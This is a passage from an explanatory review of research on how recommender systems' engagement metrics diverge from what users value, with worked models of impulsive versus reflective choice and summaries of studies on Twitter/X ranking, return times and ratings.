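The reflective part wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. The person can't always leave at that point, because they stay for as long as each item appeals to the impulsive part. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings no benefit. Therefore

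expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective part also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if the expected value isn't negative. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

The table applies the formulas to two hypothetical users, Freya and Gus, with v = 4 and W = 1.

| | q | p | Items wanted | Extra items | Total items | Value |
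|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freya at first | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| Freya, when content holds her interest longer | 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 23 |
| Freya, when content is more moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| Gus | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Both changes lengthen Freya's average session from six items to nine, but one makes her better off and the other worse off. A service that measured only average time would rate them equally. If it kept making the content more moreish, her average session would grow to 20 items, at which point the app would be worth nothing to her. Any further increase would make her stop opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit.

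Recording the length of every session wouldn't necessarily help. Under the model, a session's length depends on two random waiting times, one governed by p and the other by q, and swapping p and q doesn't change the probability of any length. At first, Freya's records of session length are therefore statistically identical to Gus's, although she gets seven times as much value as he does. Any method that uses only these records, including IOC, will give the same answer for both.

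Moreish content isn't always bad in this model, because the reflective part may enjoy it too. Longer sessions can also be worth less than shorter ones even when impulse plays no part. Suppose someone could learn the same material from ten instructional videos worth 2 each or five worth 4 each. Both sets are worth 20, but after subtracting 1 per video for the time it takes, the person gains 10 from the longer set and 15 from the shorter one.

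Other evidence could distinguish Freya from Gus. In a survey after each session, Freya would report more value the longer the session had been. Gus would report the most value after sessions of three or four items, and sessions of more than ten would on average leave him worse off. For sessions of exactly ten items, the average value is about 24 for Freya and 0.3 for Gus. A prompt to take a break would also help distinguish them, because it gives the reflective part a chance to leave. If the prompt interrupted a random item, Freya would want to continue five times out of six, and Gus only two times out of six.

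Kleinberg and colleagues did not test their model on real users, and it leaves out addiction in which past use changes how much someone enjoys later use. They acknowledge treating the reflective part's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, which is a normative assumption.

### Surveys set beside engagement

The best-known comparison of what people engage with and what they say they want is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the ranking algorithm on Twitter, now called X. The algorithm selected tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger or engage in some other way. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with this algorithm than with a chronological feed.

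In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

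Milli and colleagues found that, overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological feed's political tweets by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the participant's political opponents (by 0.24).

The ranking served people's stated preferences worse for political tweets, but not for tweets in general. The study compared people's ratings with the algorithm's selections, not with their own clicks, so it doesn't show that individuals engaged with tweets they didn't want. The algorithm may sometimes have mispredicted what a participant would engage with.

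Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined people's own behaviour in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users of X how important 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, were to them, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. For each person, they calculated the rank correlation between the person's own values and the values in different sets of posts, which is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if they are opposite.

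| Posts | Average correlation with the person's own values |
|---|---|
| From accounts the person followed | 0.30 |
| More likely to be promoted by the algorithm | −0.15 |
| Liked by the person | 0.25 (Democrats), 0.22 (Republicans) |
| Reposted by the person | 0.41 (Democrats), 0.28 (Republicans) |
| Replied to by the person | −0.07 (Democrats), 0.06 (Republicans) |

People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their stated values, but this was much less true of replies. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and that the algorithm then shows them more of these posts. The algorithm gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An analyst who treats all engagement as approval would make a similar mistake.

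There is little evidence about replies. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these were replies. Replying to an objectionable post also doesn't necessarily conflict with a person's values. Someone who cares about kindness may reply to a cruel post because it is cruel, and the next morning would still endorse having replied.

### Inferring value from when people return

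Surveys are expensive compared with behavioural records, so some researchers look for behaviour that is more likely to reflect considered judgement. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use the times when people return to a service. They reason that people keep returning to a service in the long run if it is useful to them, while the pull of merely moreish content fades quickly.

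Their model is a Hawkes process in which each visit raises the rate of later visits in two ways. At time u after a visit, its contribution to the rate is

a₁δ₁ e^(−δ₁u) + a₂δ₂ e^(−δ₂u), with δ₁ > δ₂

Here a₁ is the expected number of further visits the visit directly triggers through impulse, and a₂ is the expected number it directly triggers through usefulness. Both depend on what the person saw. The impulsive effect fades faster, at rate δ₁.

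For example, suppose that δ₁ is 4 per day and δ₂ is 1 per day. An evening of celebrity gossip has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, while one of cookery lessons has a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. Each sets off half a visit on average, but 9% of the visits set off by the gossip come more than a day later, compared with 30% for the lessons. Timing can therefore distinguish two kinds of content that generate the same number of visits.

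Agarwal and colleagues prove that return times determine both effects under certain assumptions. The analyst must know the relevant features of the content, and the content must vary enough to show how the person responds to each feature. What the service shows also can't depend on the times of the person's earlier visits. A recommendation system that learns from each visit would violate the last assumption.

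The proof shows that the record contains a fast effect and a slow one, but calling the slow one "usefulness" is a separate assumption. If someone compulsively checks an app for months after it has stopped being useful, the method will count the compulsion as usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addiction from the model.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on simulated visits. They report large errors when the two effects fade at the same speed, and much smaller ones as the gap between the speeds widens. That test used 1,024 samples of 1,000 visits each for one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to make that many visits, although the researchers suggest that a service could combine data from similar users. They acknowledge that real people may keep returning without meeting their long-term goals, but they expect return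 times to be a better guide than engagement on average.

A long gap between visits can also be caused by depleted interest. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2022), good content makes people visit more often, but frequent visits use up their interest, which recovers when they stay away. Suppose the rate of visits falls by 20% after each visit if the content is worthless, and good content adds 40% multiplied by the person's remaining interest, on a scale from 0 to 1. With full interest, good content raises the rate by 20%. When interest is down to a quarter, the rate falls by 10% even though the content is just as good. An analyst who ignored the change in interest would conclude that the content had become worse.

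Services can also ask people whether they expect to return. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, asked users of a large social media platform how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, predicted whether people returned the next day better than either engagement or answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did. When the researchers averaged each user's answers within types of content, the two questions had a correlation of 0.63, so they overlap but measure different things, since people can correctly expect to return and still wish they wouldn't.

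### Combining choices with ratings

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) use ratings to separate an item's "enrichment", meaning its inherent value to the person, from its "temptation", meaning its immediate appeal. They assume that both affect choices and ratings, but that enrichment has more weight in ratings because rating involves more reflection.

Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 2, while a reality show has 3 and 8. If the viewer's choices give enrichment a weight of 0.3 and temptation 0.7, the documentary scores 4.1 and the show 6.5, so the viewer watches the show. If the viewer's ratings give enrichment a weight of 0.8 and temptation 0.2, the scores are 7.6 and 4.0, so the viewer rates the documentary higher. An analyst who knew these scores and weights could work out each programme's enrichment and temptation.

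The result depends on the weights. An analyst who assumed that enrichment had a weight of 0.6 in ratings would calculate the documentary's enrichment as 12.3 instead of 9. The weight describes how closely a rating reflects what the person values, which is part of what the analyst wanted to find out.

### The case for trusting choices

Some economists in the revealed-preference tradition consider people's choices a better guide to their preferences than what they say, because people give something up when they choose but almost nothing when they answer a survey. For example, a viewer can say they want more documentaries without spending an evening on one.

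*Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its three authors ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight. Temptation may have kept getting in the way of what the author really wanted, or the author may have wanted to see the film all along, but less than the other things there were to do at home. Anwar and colleagues use the story to show that recommending only enriching items can fail, but it also shows that a stated wish reveals little about how strong that wish is.

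Survey answers have biases of their own. Participants in the Twitter audit answered questions about some 20 tweets, and Milli and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks but couldn't rule out fatigue. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Bakhshi and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for differences in age, region and platform use, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

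Reflection doesn't necessarily remove prejudice. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's tweets by stated preference, which made the selection less angry and less partisan than the one chosen by Twitter's algorithm. It was also less hostile overall, but mainly because it included fewer attacks on the participant's own side. Hostility towards the participant's opponents stayed about the same. The re-ranking had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so there may have been few civil ones from the other side.

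People's judgements of their own behaviour also depend on when they make them. Someone watching television at midnight feels the pleasure but not yet the tiredness, and may regret it in the morning, when only the tiredness is left. Researchers who treat the morning's judgement as the right one need a reason, such as that the viewer is calmer or better informed by then.

A gap between engagement and benefit can also arise when people choose consistently. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models people who always pick the option they value most. Most prefer popular items, but a few would love niche ones. A service that maximises clicks shows everyone popular items, because a click on something a person loves counts the same as a click on something they mildly like. People's choices are a good guide to what they value here, but the service has to offer niche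 items to learn who loves them. In one version of the model, showing a mixture at first and then adapting to each person's choices raises the total benefit by 53% and lowers engagement by only 0.12%.

Some choices also express a judgement about other choices. Someone who turns off autoplay at noon is deciding whether videos will play automatically at midnight. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer model how temptation affects such commitments, so an analyst who accepts only choices as evidence can still study self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching how many people add break reminders to their own feeds. If the number rises as a service increases engagement, the extra engagement is probably not what those people want. But the person who turned off autoplay at noon may turn it back on at midnight, and a record of both choices doesn't show which one they would endorse.
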